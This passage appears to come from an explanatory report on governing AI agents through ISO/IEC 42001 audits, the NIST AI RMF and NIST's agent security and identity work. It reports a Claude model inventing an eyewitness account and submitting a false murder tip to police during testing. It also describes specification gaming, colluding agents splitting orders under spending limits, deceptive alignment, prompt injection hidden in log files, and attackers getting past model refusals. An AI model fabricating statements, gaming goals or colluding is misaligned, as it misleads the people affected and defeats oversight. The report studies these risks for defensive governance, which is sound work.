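Yearly audit visits look far apart given how quickly agents are improving. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of tasks agents can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it would grow eightfold between yearly visits and about 500-fold over the life of a certificate. Task length is not a direct measure of danger, and a given company may not use every new ability. The paper recommends regular performance tests and accredited outside auditors. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance and certification, so he has a commercial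 interest in that conclusion, but the long interval between visits is a real problem. Some newer certificates for agents already include repeated technical tests.

### The evidence an auditor would need for an agent

The clauses in NABCB's form don't mention agents, so an auditor has to work from ISO/IEC 42001 and the company's own rules. The table separates the standard's requirements from proposals that would be useful. The entries for documentation and logs depend on Annex A controls, which a company can exclude with a justification.

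| Evidence | What ISO/IEC 42001 requires | What is only a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of agents and permissions | Documentation of each AI system's resources | A list of every agent with its tools, credentials, permissions and a responsible person |
| Action logs | Event logs, at least while the system is in use | Enough detail to reconstruct a run |
| Approval records | Nothing for individual actions, unless the company's own procedures call for them | A record of who approved each action, when, and what they saw first |
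| New assessment after a change | A new risk assessment when significant changes are proposed or occur | A fixed list of triggers, such as any new model, tool or permission |

An inventory is most useful when the auditor can compare it with another record, such as the company's access system, which lists every account that can log in to its servers. If one of those accounts belongs to an agent that is missing from the inventory, the company may never have assessed that agent. This check takes an afternoon and requires little knowledge of AI.

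To test the logs, an auditor could choose a night when the operations agent switched off the backups and ask an engineer to explain what happened. The right question here is Koch and Wellbrock's question of whether somebody can reconstruct a disputed action. A list of commands would not be enough, because if an attacker had planted an instruction in a file, the commands would show that the agent switched off the backups but not why. The engineer would also need the model version, the prompt and whatever the agent had read beforehand.

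Approval records should include times, because an auditor could not spot the operations agent's four-second approvals from a column of ticks.

The auditor could compare the dates when an agent's model, prompt, tools or permissions changed with the dates of the risk assessments. The company would need to explain any change without an assessment. It may say that the change was not significant, and the auditor may have to accept this because ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't define "significant".

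A company can make any of these proposals binding on itself by writing it into its procedures, because auditors check whether it follows them. This gives companies a reason to keep their procedures vague. A company that promises to review every agent's permissions monthly and misses a month has a nonconformity, while one that promises a review "as appropriate" may have none, even though it does less. The main protection against this is the auditors' duty to check that the company has identified the necessary controls, which works only if they are willing to call a vague procedure inadequate.

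A logging standard would give auditors firmer criteria for checking logs. ISO/IEC 24970, the planned standard on AI system logging, was still unpublished at the last confirmed stage. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes its scope as common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, for use alongside a risk management system. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2026) shows that voting on an earlier draft ended on 10 February 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft had reached the final stage before publication by early June. The European edition will take longer, with publication planned for June 2027 (iTeh Standards, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*).

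A company certified against ISO/IEC 42001 could adopt the new standard voluntarily, or a customer could insist on it, but publication alone would not oblige the company to use it. Even if the company used the standard, a log that recorded a whole night's work as one event would do little to explain the missing backups.

### Anthropic's certificate and the false police tip

Anthropic's announcement of its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate describes policies, testing, monitoring and oversight, but does not specify which products or activities are in scope. It refers readers to the company's Trust Center for the certificate. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) has an ISO/IEC 42001 entry that the company created or renewed on 21 October 2025, with no scope or expiry date. The certificate would run until about January 2028 on the usual three-year cycle, but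 the entry does not prove that it is valid today. The first audit took place before ISO/IEC 42006 came out, so the auditors could not have followed the published version.

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account, submits false murder tip* (Sinkewicz, 2026) notes that this was automated testing rather than work for a customer. The model came across a police page with a tip form and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

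Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that it had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The company disclosed it on 9 October, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

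The incident doesn't show that the auditors got something wrong, though they may have. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means that the auditors found a working system for managing AI risks, within a stated scope and on the evidence they sampled. It is not a guarantee that a company's models will never do anything harmful. Anthropic did not say in its announcement whether the scope of its certificate includes internal tests on live websites. The tip also came 18 months after the certificate, so the auditors who recommended certification could not have found a record of it.

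A management system should lead to some of what happened next. The test left a record, and Anthropic eventually found the tip and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Clause 10 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires this sort of response when something goes wrong.

There may still have been a nonconformity. If Anthropic's procedures required a weekly review of the test logs, for instance, somebody failed to follow them. If nobody had assessed the risk of letting a model use real websites, that could be a more serious failure. An auditor would have good reason to ask about both at the next visit. The public may never learn the answers, because certification bodies have to keep most of what they find confidential.

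An auditor could have questioned this instruction beforehand. It left the model to judge whether a submission was "destructive", which depends on the situation. Software can enforce a ban on submitting any form much more easily than a ban on destructive submissions. But an auditor with a week or two at a large AI developer would have to be lucky to pick this test, and this line of its instructions, from everything in scope.

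The incident is stronger evidence about the limits of yearly checks for systems that act every day. If an agent is equally likely to go wrong on any day and auditors visit once a year, the next visit is six months away on average. Anthropic's 72 days were too long for the police but well under half of that six-month wait. Auditors also have to find the right record once they arrive. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts after other cases in which its models had reached the open internet by mistake, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. A person looking at one transcript per second without sleeping would need about 15 years to look at them all.

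Only software can search records on that scale, and it has to run all year. The auditor can usefully check whether the company runs such searches, how quickly they detect a forbidden action and who responds. For example, the auditor could ask the company to plant a harmless forbidden action in a test and time how long the monitoring takes to raise an alarm. ISO/IEC 42006 does not require this, but an auditor can ask to watch a process at work. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic will keep live access off until it has confirmed that its monitoring measures "reliably catch behaviors like these". Anthropic's next auditors could reasonably ask to see the evidence for that.

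## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) gives organisations a list of results to aim for, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements. It is free and meant for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. Congress required the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST published it on 26 January 2023 after three workshops and two public drafts.

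The framework's definition of an AI system covers AI agents, although the framework never mentions them. The definition includes systems that pursue given objectives by producing decisions "influencing real or virtual environments", with varying levels of autonomy. The operations agent's changes to live servers are decisions of this kind. A company that uses the framework therefore has no good reason to leave out its agents, although it may not find much specific guidance on them.

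### How the framework defines risk

NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how large its consequences would be. This is narrower than the "effect of uncertainty" in ISO/IEC 42001. The consequences can be good or bad, but most of the framework is about harm to individuals, organisations, society or the environment.

NIST gives no formula for combining the two parts. Multiplying them is the obvious method, but it can give very different risks the same score. Suppose the operations agent makes one kind of mistake on one night in 100, taking the service down for 10 minutes, and another kind on one night in 10,000, taking it down for 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. Each causes an average of 0.1 minutes of downtime a night. Most customers would hardly notice the first, but the second might drive many of them away. The company needs a way to treat the two differently,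 and the framework doesn't provide one.

Estimating the likelihood is usually harder than combining the numbers. Laboratory results may not hold in real use, suppliers may not explain how they measured risk, and people can game a metric once they know it matters. If an AI system replaces human work, the organisation also needs to compare its performance with that of humans, which is difficult when the system does the work differently. NIST warns that a risk nobody can measure reliably isn't necessarily high or low. This matters for agents because a company may treat a lack of known failures as evidence that its agent is safe.

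### Seven characteristics of trustworthy AI

The framework breaks trustworthiness into seven characteristics. The examples in the table are invented.

| Characteristic | Rough meaning | A question about the two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | The system does what its intended use requires, and keeps doing it | Do the applicants ranked highest turn out to be good at the job? |
| Safe | It does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions | Can an engineer stop the operations agent halfway through a change? |
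| Secure and resilient | It withstands attacks and unexpected events, or fails gracefully | What happens if an attacker hides an instruction in a log file? |
| Accountable and transparent | People can find out about the system and its outputs, and someone answers for the results | Can a rejected applicant learn that an agent was involved? |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how the system produced an output and what the output means | Can an engineer find out why the agent switched off the backups? |
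| Privacy-enhanced | It protects people's control over information about themselves | Does another supplier's calendar agent see applicants' CVs? |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | The organisation deals with discrimination and other harmful bias | Do older applicants rank below equally qualified younger ones? |

NIST treats validity and reliability as the foundation for the other characteristics, because a system that doesn't work isn't trustworthy, however private or secure it is. The characteristics can also conflict. For example, if the employer deletes applicants' ages to protect their privacy, it can no longer easily check whether the recruitment agent disadvantages older people. NIST says that analysis can reveal such a conflict, but people have to settle it by choosing the metrics and thresholds, and they should be able to justify their choices.

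### Govern, Map, Measure and Manage

The framework's core has four functions, divided into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes a result in a sentence or two. Organisations can work on the functions in any order and choose which subcategories to use, but NIST expects most to set up the Govern function first and then turn to Map.

Govern covers the organisation's policies, responsibilities and culture. GOVERN 1.6 calls for a way to inventory AI systems, and GOVERN 2.3 calls for executives to take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. GOVERN 3.2 calls for policies that define the roles of people and AI systems, including who oversees what. The company with the operations agent could use such a policy to specify whether an engineer approves changes beforehand or only reviews them in the morning. NIST accepts that arrangements can range from fully manual to fully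 autonomous, and suggests that some AI systems, such as those that improve video compression, may need no human oversight.

In Map, the organisation works to understand the setting in which a system will be used. Under MAP 1.1, it documents the system's purposes, users, relevant laws and possible effects. MAP 3.5 covers processes for human oversight, and MAP 4.2 covers controls on components, including those from other companies. By the end of Map, the organisation should know enough to make a first decision about whether to go ahead, or whether it needs AI at all. Making this decision early is one of the framework's better ideas, because a company will find it much harder to abandon an agent after spending a year building it.

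The Measure function covers testing and monitoring. Under MEASURE 2.3, the organisation tests the system in conditions similar to those in which it will run, and under MEASURE 2.4 it monitors the system's behaviour after launch. Under MEASURE 2.6, which is more demanding, the organisation should demonstrate that the system is safe, that it can fail safely, and that the remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance. The voluntary NIST framework is more ambitious about evaluating AI systems than the certifiable ISO/IEC 42001. The ISO standard also has controls for testing, but it concentrates on the organisation's processes, whereas 13 of the 22 subcategories under Measure are about evaluating the AI system.

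In Manage, the organisation acts on what it has learned. Under MANAGE 1.1, it decides whether development or deployment should proceed. MANAGE 1.3 covers responses to the most serious risks, which the organisation can reduce, transfer, avoid or accept. MANAGE 2.4 calls for a way to override or switch off a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use, and for people responsible for doing so. For the operations agent, somebody has to be reachable at any hour and know what state the servers will be in if they stop the agent in the middle of a change, because stopping it then could be worse than letting it finish.

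An online companion, the AI RMF Playbook, suggests steps towards these results. Like the framework, it is voluntary. NIST planned to consider comments on it twice a year, and NIST (2025) announced additions to make it more interactive.

### Why there are no tiers, limits or certificates

Risk tolerance is an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. NIST does not prescribe a level of tolerance, because it considers acceptable risk highly dependent on context. An error by the same model might be harmless in a film recommendation but disastrous in a hospital. NIST also designed the framework to work in every sector and under any country's laws. It says organisations should follow existing legal or industry limits and, where there are none, define a "reasonable" tolerance of their own, though it does not specify what counts as reasonable.

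NIST does not set fixed risk tiers, which would have required it to make many of the judgements about context that it wanted to leave to others. It offers only loose advice on priorities. A system that affects people or was trained on sensitive data may deserve more attention at first, and one that deals only with other computers and was trained on non-sensitive data may deserve less. This advice works well for the recruitment agent, but it could lead a company to underestimate the risks of the operations agent, which mostly deals with servers. NIST does add that systems with no direct contact with people can still affect their safety.

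The framework's closest approach to a firm limit is its guidance on unacceptable risk. If severe harm is already happening or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage the risk, but the organisation itself judges when risk has become unacceptable.

NIST says that the actions in the AI RMF are not a checklist, and it sets no minimum number of subcategories that a company must address. Two companies could both truthfully say that they use the framework while having hardly any practices in common, so a certificate would make little sense. Some US states have nevertheless given companies legal credit for using it.

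As with ISO/IEC 42001, outsiders learn little from a company's claim to follow the framework, because the company sets its own limits. NIST acknowledges that using the framework will not by itself create the right incentives. In 2023, it left it to future evaluations to determine whether the framework makes AI more trustworthy.

Customers could ask companies for two documents that the framework describes. A Current Profile sets out how an organisation manages AI risk now, and a Target Profile sets out what it wants to achieve. Comparing them would show what work remains, which is more informative than a website's claim that a product is "aligned with NIST", though a company might be reluctant to share them.

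### The Generative AI Profile

NIST also uses profiles to apply the framework to a particular technology, sector or use. The best known is *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called the Generative AI Profile, which NIST published on 26 July of that year. A 2023 executive order by President Biden required it. Dhiman notes that the order was rescinded in January 2025, but NIST still lists the Profile among its current documents.

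The Profile describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- confabulation, which means stating falsehoods confidently
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- loss of privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias, and outputs that are too uniform
- poor interaction between people and AI, such as relying on it too much
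- damage to the reliability of public information
- weaker information security
- infringement of intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- problems that come from suppliers' data, models and software

The Profile then suggests 212 actions, each with a code that links it to a subcategory of the AI RMF. GV-1.3-002, for instance, is the second action under GOVERN 1.3. It recommends setting minimum performance thresholds and reviewing them before approving deployment. GV-1.3-007 recommends a plan for halting a system that poses an unacceptable risk. The Profile also lists factors for organisations to consider when they define risk tiers, such as harm to fundamental rights and the possibility of malicious use. It does not define tiers, and organisations can keep the ones they already have.

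The Profile contains almost nothing about AI agents. The phrase "autonomous agents" occurs once, in a list of security threats that also includes reverse engineering and model theft. There it refers to a possible danger to an organisation's AI system, not a system that the organisation runs. Elsewhere in the text, "agents" refers only to chemical and biological agents. It is a mistake to cite the Profile as a source of requirements for AI agents, because it barely covers them and all 212 of its actions are suggestions.

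Several of the actions would still help with an agent. One is to record the version of the underlying model and who oversees the system, and another is to track when human operators override its decisions. The Profile also covers indirect prompt injection, its term for attacks like the hidden instruction in the operations agent's log file.

NIST's Generative AI Profile has suggestions for only 49 of the framework's 72 subcategories. It has none for MAP 3.5 on human oversight, MEASURE 2.4 on monitoring a system's behaviour after launch, or MANAGE 1.1 on whether to proceed, all of which are important for agents. These gaps exist because the working group behind the Profile concentrated on governance, testing before deployment, incident disclosure and content provenance (tracing where content came from), and because NIST left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. That was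 a defensible choice in 2024, but as a result the Profile contains a lot about watermarks and very little about what an AI system should be allowed to do with its tools.

### The recruitment agent in the four functions

Suppose an employer wants to use the recruitment agent to fill jobs in a call centre. The details are invented, but the steps follow the framework and the Profile.

Under Govern, the employer makes its head of human resources responsible for the decision to launch. Before anyone sees test results, she decides that the agent's shortlisting rates for qualified applicants under 40 and for those aged 40 or over may differ by no more than five percentage points. The legal team lists the discrimination laws that apply, in case they are stricter.

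Under Map, the employer writes down what the agent will do and whom it could affect, including applicants who will never know that it read their applications. The employer also considers what the Profile calls algorithmic monoculture. If many employers use the same model, all of them may turn down a person it wrongly ranks low. The employer notes that an agent with access to the mail system could reject people by itself, but decides that the idea is worth testing.

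Under the Measure function, the employer runs the agent on 1,000 past applications, 600 from people under 40 and 400 from older people. The agent shortlists 150 of the younger applicants (25%) and 64 of the older ones (16%). A measure called demographic parity requires these percentages to be equal. If the agent treated both groups alike, a gap of nine points or more would occur by chance less than once in a thousand such tests.

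The older applicants might have been less qualified, so two experienced recruiters assess all the applications with ages and dates removed. They judge 200 of the younger applicants and 130 of the older ones to be qualified. The agent had shortlisted 120 of the qualified younger applicants (60%) but only 52 of the qualified older ones (40%). Comparing these rates tests for what statisticians call equal opportunity, and the gap is 20 percentage points. NIST mentions both measures in the Profile but doesn't say which to use, and a system can pass one and fail the other. The true gap may be larger if the recruiters undervalue experience that older applicants tend to have.

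Under the Manage function, the head of human resources refuses to launch the agent because the 20-point gap is well above her limit. Engineers find that the agent marks people down for graduating long ago, so they hide graduation dates from it. On a new set of applications of similar size, the gap among qualified applicants falls to four points. This is within the limit, but with so few people the margin of error is about 11 points. The employer would need about five times as many qualified applicants to reduce that margin to five points.

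She therefore approves a restricted launch. The agent may rank applicants and book interviews but not send rejections, and a recruiter reads every low-ranked application before turning anyone down. The employer recalculates the gap each month as more people apply, and will switch the ranking off if the evidence shows a gap of more than five points.

The framework helped here by making the employer choose a measure, test the agent and give one person responsibility for the decision, but it did not supply the five-point limit. Another employer could have set the limit at 25 points, launched the first version and said just as truthfully that it used the AI RMF. The framework would not have prevented that launch, though discrimination law might have.

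### The revision and the critical infrastructure profile

NIST is revising version 1.0 of the framework, according to *AI Risk Management Framework*, the agency's main web page on the subject. No public draft seems to have appeared yet. When NIST published the framework, it promised a review with formal outside input no later than 2028.

Part of the revision is political. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary*. The clearest target in version 1.0 is the third category of Govern, which covers workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. Misinformation features much more in the Generative AI Profile than in version 1.0. The notice doesn't mention fairness or bias, so MEASURE 2.11, which covers the kind of test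 the employer ran on its recruitment agent, may stay. None of these instructions concerns agents.

NIST's plans for critical infrastructure are more relevant. In April 2026, NIST announced a profile for operators of essential services, whose failure could endanger many people. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) lists examples of AI systems the profile might cover, starting with AI agents that respond to cybersecurity incidents autonomously within tested and verified guardrails. If the company with the operations agent ran a power grid, this profile would probably suit it better than anything NIST has published under the AI RMF.

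The note also lists strict needs in critical infrastructure, including deterministic behaviour, meaning that the same input always produces the same result. Agents built on language models often don't behave this way. One solution would be to let the agent propose actions and have simpler, predictable software decide which ones to allow. Sheh and Stanley mention such fail-safe controllers for robots and vehicles, but not for software agents. Their two-page note contains no guidance yet. In it, they invite operators and others to contribute examples, problems and existing rules for the profile to consider.

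### The Berkeley profile for agents

NIST prescribes no template for profiles, so outsiders can write their own. In February 2026, the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, published a 67-page *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* by Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and four colleagues. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), they argue that model-centred approaches cannot deal adequately with agents, which make decisions independently and can generate their own goals. The launch notice, Bay Area Science's *Introducing the Agentic AI Risk Management Profile*, says that agents share many risks with other advanced AI but that their independence calls for tailored methods.

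The Berkeley profile introduces governance controls for increasingly autonomous agents and adds detailed guidance on the Measure function. Speeki's *Measuring agentic AI risk* explains that measurement needs extra attention because common evaluation methods don't reliably detect collusion between agents, the pursuit of goals over long periods, or deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals but has others. Speeki, a compliance vendor, has an interest in making the problem sound serious, but testing two purchasing agents separately would not reveal, for example, that they collude by splitting large orders to stay under a spending limit.

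The 2023 text fits agents poorly in places. MAP 2.1 calls for defining the tasks a system will support, and gives classifiers, generative models and recommenders as examples. An agent that sets its own intermediate goals may take on tasks that nobody defined. The operations agent, told to clear a storage warning, could decide it first needs wider permissions. GOVERN 3.2 covers the division of roles between people and AI, but not between agents. MANAGE 2.4 covers switching a system off, but not what happens to work it has already passed to other agents.

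The AI RMF itself, though, deals throughout with whole systems rather than just models, including the people around them and the setting in which they work, and it warns that risks can grow as systems change. Its main weakness with agents is that it is too general. A careful company could think of the spending-limit problem while working through Map and Measure, but a less careful one would need somebody to point it out, which is the strongest argument for a separate profile.

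NIST has not adopted the Berkeley profile, so it has no official status. The agency's own work on agents has so far focused on security.

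## NIST's work on agent security and identity

On 17 February 2026, NIST's AI centre (then CAISI, now CAISSI) launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, the initiative aims to help people adopt agents with confidence, and to help agents work securely for their users and smoothly with each other. The announcement also mentions cementing US dominance in the technology, so the initiative is partly industrial policy.

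NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) has three pillars. The first is industry-led standards. NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards, writes voluntary guidelines, and works with other agencies to keep a leading role in international standards bodies. The second is open protocols. The National Science Foundation funds work on the shared technical rules that agents use to connect to tools and to each other. The third is research, which covers agent identity and tests of agents' security.

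Some of this work predates the initiative. NIST proposed security controls for agents in August 2025 and asked the public for information about agent security in January 2026. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the centre also planned online listening sessions for April on barriers to using AI in finance, health care and education.

By early December 2026, NIST had published drafts, blog posts and a workshop report. It had apparently not finished its security controls for agents or its guide to agent identity, the two documents that would probably be most useful to a company that uses agents.

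### Replies to the request for information

The request asked about threats to agents, ways to secure them and assess their security, limits on the environments in which they run, and further research. It covered both attacks and damage by models that nobody has tampered with. For example, the operations agent, told to get rid of storage warnings, might switch them off. Researchers call this specification gaming, because the system meets the wording of its goal but defeats the purpose.

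Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, review more than 80 substantive replies for the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank. Respondents most often asked NIST to extend its existing documents to agents rather than create a new framework. They are probably right, since many of the controls an agent needs already exist, although companies that have built their compliance work around those documents have an obvious interest in asking for this. Japan's national body in SC 42, the committee behind ISO/IEC 42001, also replied.

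Several respondents argued that a company should not rely on the model to refuse harmful instructions. Two of them cited research in which attackers who adapted their methods got past such defences more than 90% of the time. The alternative is to put at least one fixed check outside the model. For example, if the operations agent must never touch the payment servers, the software that guards those servers should reject every command the agent sends.

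Other replies asked for more human oversight as the stakes rise. Docusign, which sells software for signing contracts, described an agent that renews a million-dollar contract without a checkpoint. Researchers at Princeton argued that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%, which they contrasted with today's agents. If those figures applied to each action and the operations agent took 200 actions a night, it would fail about once every five nights at the lower figure and once every 500 nights at the higher one.

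### From a catalogue to a control overlay

A control overlay is a ready-made selection of security controls for one kind of system. NIST plans to build its overlays for AI from SP 800-53, a catalogue of about a thousand security and privacy controls in 20 families, such as access control, audit and personnel security. US federal agencies must use the catalogue, and many companies use it by choice.

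No system needs all of these controls, so an organisation starts from a low, moderate or high baseline. To choose one, it rates how much harm would follow if the system lost confidentiality (the wrong people read the data), integrity (the data or settings become wrong) or availability (the system stops working). The highest of the three ratings determines the baseline. If the company with the operations agent rated a loss of availability as high and the other two as moderate, it would start from the high baseline.

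The organisation then tailors the baseline by dropping controls that don't apply, adding others from the catalogue, and setting values that NIST deliberately leaves blank, such as how often to review accounts. An overlay is a baseline tailored once for a whole class of systems and published with explanations, so that other organisations can start from it.

The table shows what tailoring might produce for the operations agent. The controls are real, but the entries in the last column are invented.

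| Control | What it normally requires | Possible version for the operations agent |
|---|---|---|
| PS-3 Personnel screening | Background checks on people before they get access | Check the engineers who can rewrite the agent's prompt, since the agent has no background to check |
| AC-2 Account management | A manager for every account, and a review at intervals that the organisation chooses | Review the agent's account every week and after any change of model or tools |
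| AC-6 Least privilege | Only the access that a task needs | Separate permissions for reading settings, changing them and deleting data |
| IA-9 Service identification and authentication | Proof of identity from software services before they communicate | Add this control, which none of the three baselines includes |
| AU-3 Content of audit records | A record of what happened, when, where and who was involved | Also record the model version, the prompt version and the person the agent was acting for |

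Entries like these are much more specific than the clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 or the outcomes in the AI RMF. An assessor can check in a few minutes whether anyone reviewed the agent's account last week. The company would still have to make some choices, because an overlay written for every agent in every organisation cannot specify which settings the company's own agent may change at night.

NIST plans five overlays, one each for generative AI use, predictive AI (systems that classify or forecast), single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS in October 2026. As of its 20 October update, the project page offered an outline only for predictive AI and listed no draft for either agent overlay.

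By then, 14 months had passed since NIST (2025) released the concept paper for the overlays. At the doubling rate that Trout and colleagues report, the length of tasks that agents can complete alone would have grown about elevenfold in that time. Predictive AI is an easier place to start because it is better understood, but companies lack guidance more in other areas. They don't have to wait for NIST, because the catalogue is free and their own security staff can tailor it to an agent now.

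The overlay for groups of agents will probably be the hardest to write. Suppose the operations agent deletes an old copy of a database to free space, and a backup agent deletes another copy because it looks like a duplicate. Each agent has stayed within its permissions, but the company has lost both copies. Controls that check one account at a time would not catch this.

### How an agent gets an identity

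When the operations agent requests a change to a server's settings, the server must verify the agent's identity, which security engineers call authentication, and determine whether the agent may make the change, which they call authorization. Companies have long had systems that do both for employees and ordinary software. In March, the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, published *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a paper on how to extend these systems to agents.

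NIST's work on agent security and identity started with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It proposes a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them. The project would cover how to identify agents, grant them access, link them to the people they act for, log their actions, and keep track of the data they rely on. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the listing for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference session listed for 10 November. The listing still describes the demonstration project as planned.

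Fisher and Galluzzo, who helped write the paper, used the responses in NIST's August blog post *Back to the Future*. They warn that companies rushing to use agents are repeating old mistakes. Employees lend agents their own logins, so the records don't show whether the employee or the agent acted. Developers give agents permanent keys and leave them unprotected in configuration files, where anyone who finds a key can use it. Companies also give agents much broader access than they need. Giving an agent a permanent administrator password, which ISO/IEC 42001 would allow, combines at least two of these mistakes.

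Fisher and Galluzzo recommend that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. They promised a follow-up with principles for designing systems that manage these identities. NIST published the second post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), on 27 October.

Most of the technology already exists. The concept paper lists several candidate standards, and the example below relies mainly on three of them. SPIFFE gives a running program a cryptographic identity that it cannot copy from another program. OAuth lets a person or system grant limited access through a token, a piece of data that the agent presents with each request. SCIM lets a company create, change and remove accounts across many systems at once.

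### One night with the operations agent

Suppose the company from the earlier examples rebuilds its operations agent along these lines. The company enters the agent in a register and names the head of infrastructure as responsible for it. When the agent starts work at 10 p.m., the identity system checks that the program is the registered one and issues it a cryptographic identity. The agent no longer uses an engineer's login, so every other system can tell it apart from the staff.

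The on-call engineer then delegates some of her authority to the agent. Until 8 a.m., it may clear temporary files and restart services on her behalf, but it may not change who can read customer data. She cannot delegate access she doesn't have.

When the storage warning appears at three o'clock, the agent asks to delete temporary files on one server. A separate policy service checks this request against the engineer's delegation, approves it, and issues a token that works only on that server for five minutes. A token stolen halfway through its life would be useful for two and a half minutes, compared with 12 hours for the one-day credentials in the company's earlier version. The company can reduce the danger further by tying each token to a secret key that only the agent holds, so a thief would need both.

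Deleting the files doesn't free enough space, so the agent tries to move some customer records to another store and requests permission to change the access settings. The company's risk register identifies this change as the step that makes the records public. The policy service denies the request because the engineer excluded that permission, and the agent has to wake her. She reviews the request, decides something is wrong and disables the agent's account. SCIM passes the change to the connected systems. A token the agent already holds may keep working until it expires, so withdrawing access can take up to five minutes.

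In the morning, the company can use the token to trace each action to the agent, and then to the engineer who delegated the authority. The log also shows which warning and files the agent read beforehand. This is most of the evidence an auditor would want to reconstruct a run.

The trail shows who delegated authority, but not who is to blame. The engineer may have been careless, or she may have clicked through a standard form that the head of infrastructure designed. The company should decide in advance what each of them is responsible for, because the identity system can only record that decision.

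### What permissions leave open

The refusal at three o'clock happened only because someone had anticipated the danger. Booth and colleagues ask how a company can limit an agent to the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. The agent will wake the engineer all night if the limits are too tight, but it may do something harmful that nobody ruled out if they are too loose. The paper leaves this question, probably its hardest, to respondents.

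They also ask what happens when an agent combines data. The operations agent might have permission to read a staff rota and a log of door entries. Neither is very sensitive, but together they could show which employee is alone in the building at night. Setting permissions for each file separately would not prevent this, so the company may need a rule about combining them.

A reader commented on the August post that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does there. This is right, and it is also true of employees, but employees usually work slowly enough for a colleague to notice a mistake. A system that checks each request separately would also miss a dangerous sequence of permitted steps, such as switching off the backups and then restarting a database, so the company would still need rules like those Koch and Wellbrock describe.

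Asking a human for approval more often does little to solve the problem. Fisher and Galluzzo compare agents that constantly ask for approval to a known attack in which someone receives so many login requests that they eventually accept one. The engineer who approved most requests within four seconds had reached a similar state without any attacker. One remedy they mention is a "flight plan", a set of actions that a person approves in advance. The engineer could read one plan properly at ten in the evening, and the agent would need to wake her only before departing from the plan.

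The planned project also has a narrow scope. Booth and colleagues focus on agents inside a company, which can control both the agents and the systems they use, and leave out agents from untrusted outside sources. That would cover the operations agent, but only part of what the recruitment agent faces, because job applicants may send their own agents. The employer would have to decide whether an unfamiliar agent really represents the applicant it names, and whether it may see that applicant's interview times. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) likewise treats delegated authority and access control for highly autonomous agents as long-term questions.

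Several companies that replied to NIST are promoting their own designs for agent identity. Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that if NIST built its guide around one of these designs, competitors might have to adapt their products to it, and the company behind it could keep that advantage for years. NIST could reduce this risk by showing that products based on different designs can work together, which would also suit the initiative's aim of helping agents from different suppliers cooperate.

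### A shared vocabulary for attacks

If a supplier and its customer use different names for the same kind of attack, the customer may not realise that a warning applies to its own agent. NIST is trying to prevent this with a draft taxonomy, SP 2400-102, published on 9 November 2026. According to the abstract of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), the taxonomy classifies attacks by the type of AI, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's aims, abilities and knowledge. It also covers ways to reduce the damage and includes a glossary.

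The draft has a new index of attacks on agents, so that other documents can cite specific entries. NIST (2026) is taking comments on the draft until 18 December. The taxonomy imposes no requirements, but it could make other documents more precise. NIST already intends to use the 2025 edition in its control overlays. An overlay could list the attacks each control is meant to stop, so a company could see which attacks it had not covered.

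### Security and other harms

Nearly all of this work treats agents as a security problem. NIST limits the planned overlays to protecting confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the identity project is about controlling access. This covers most of what can go wrong with the operations agent, since exposed customer records are a loss of confidentiality and an outage is a loss of availability. It covers much less of what can go wrong with the recruitment agent, which could have its own identity, narrow permissions and excellent logs and still rank older applicants lower.

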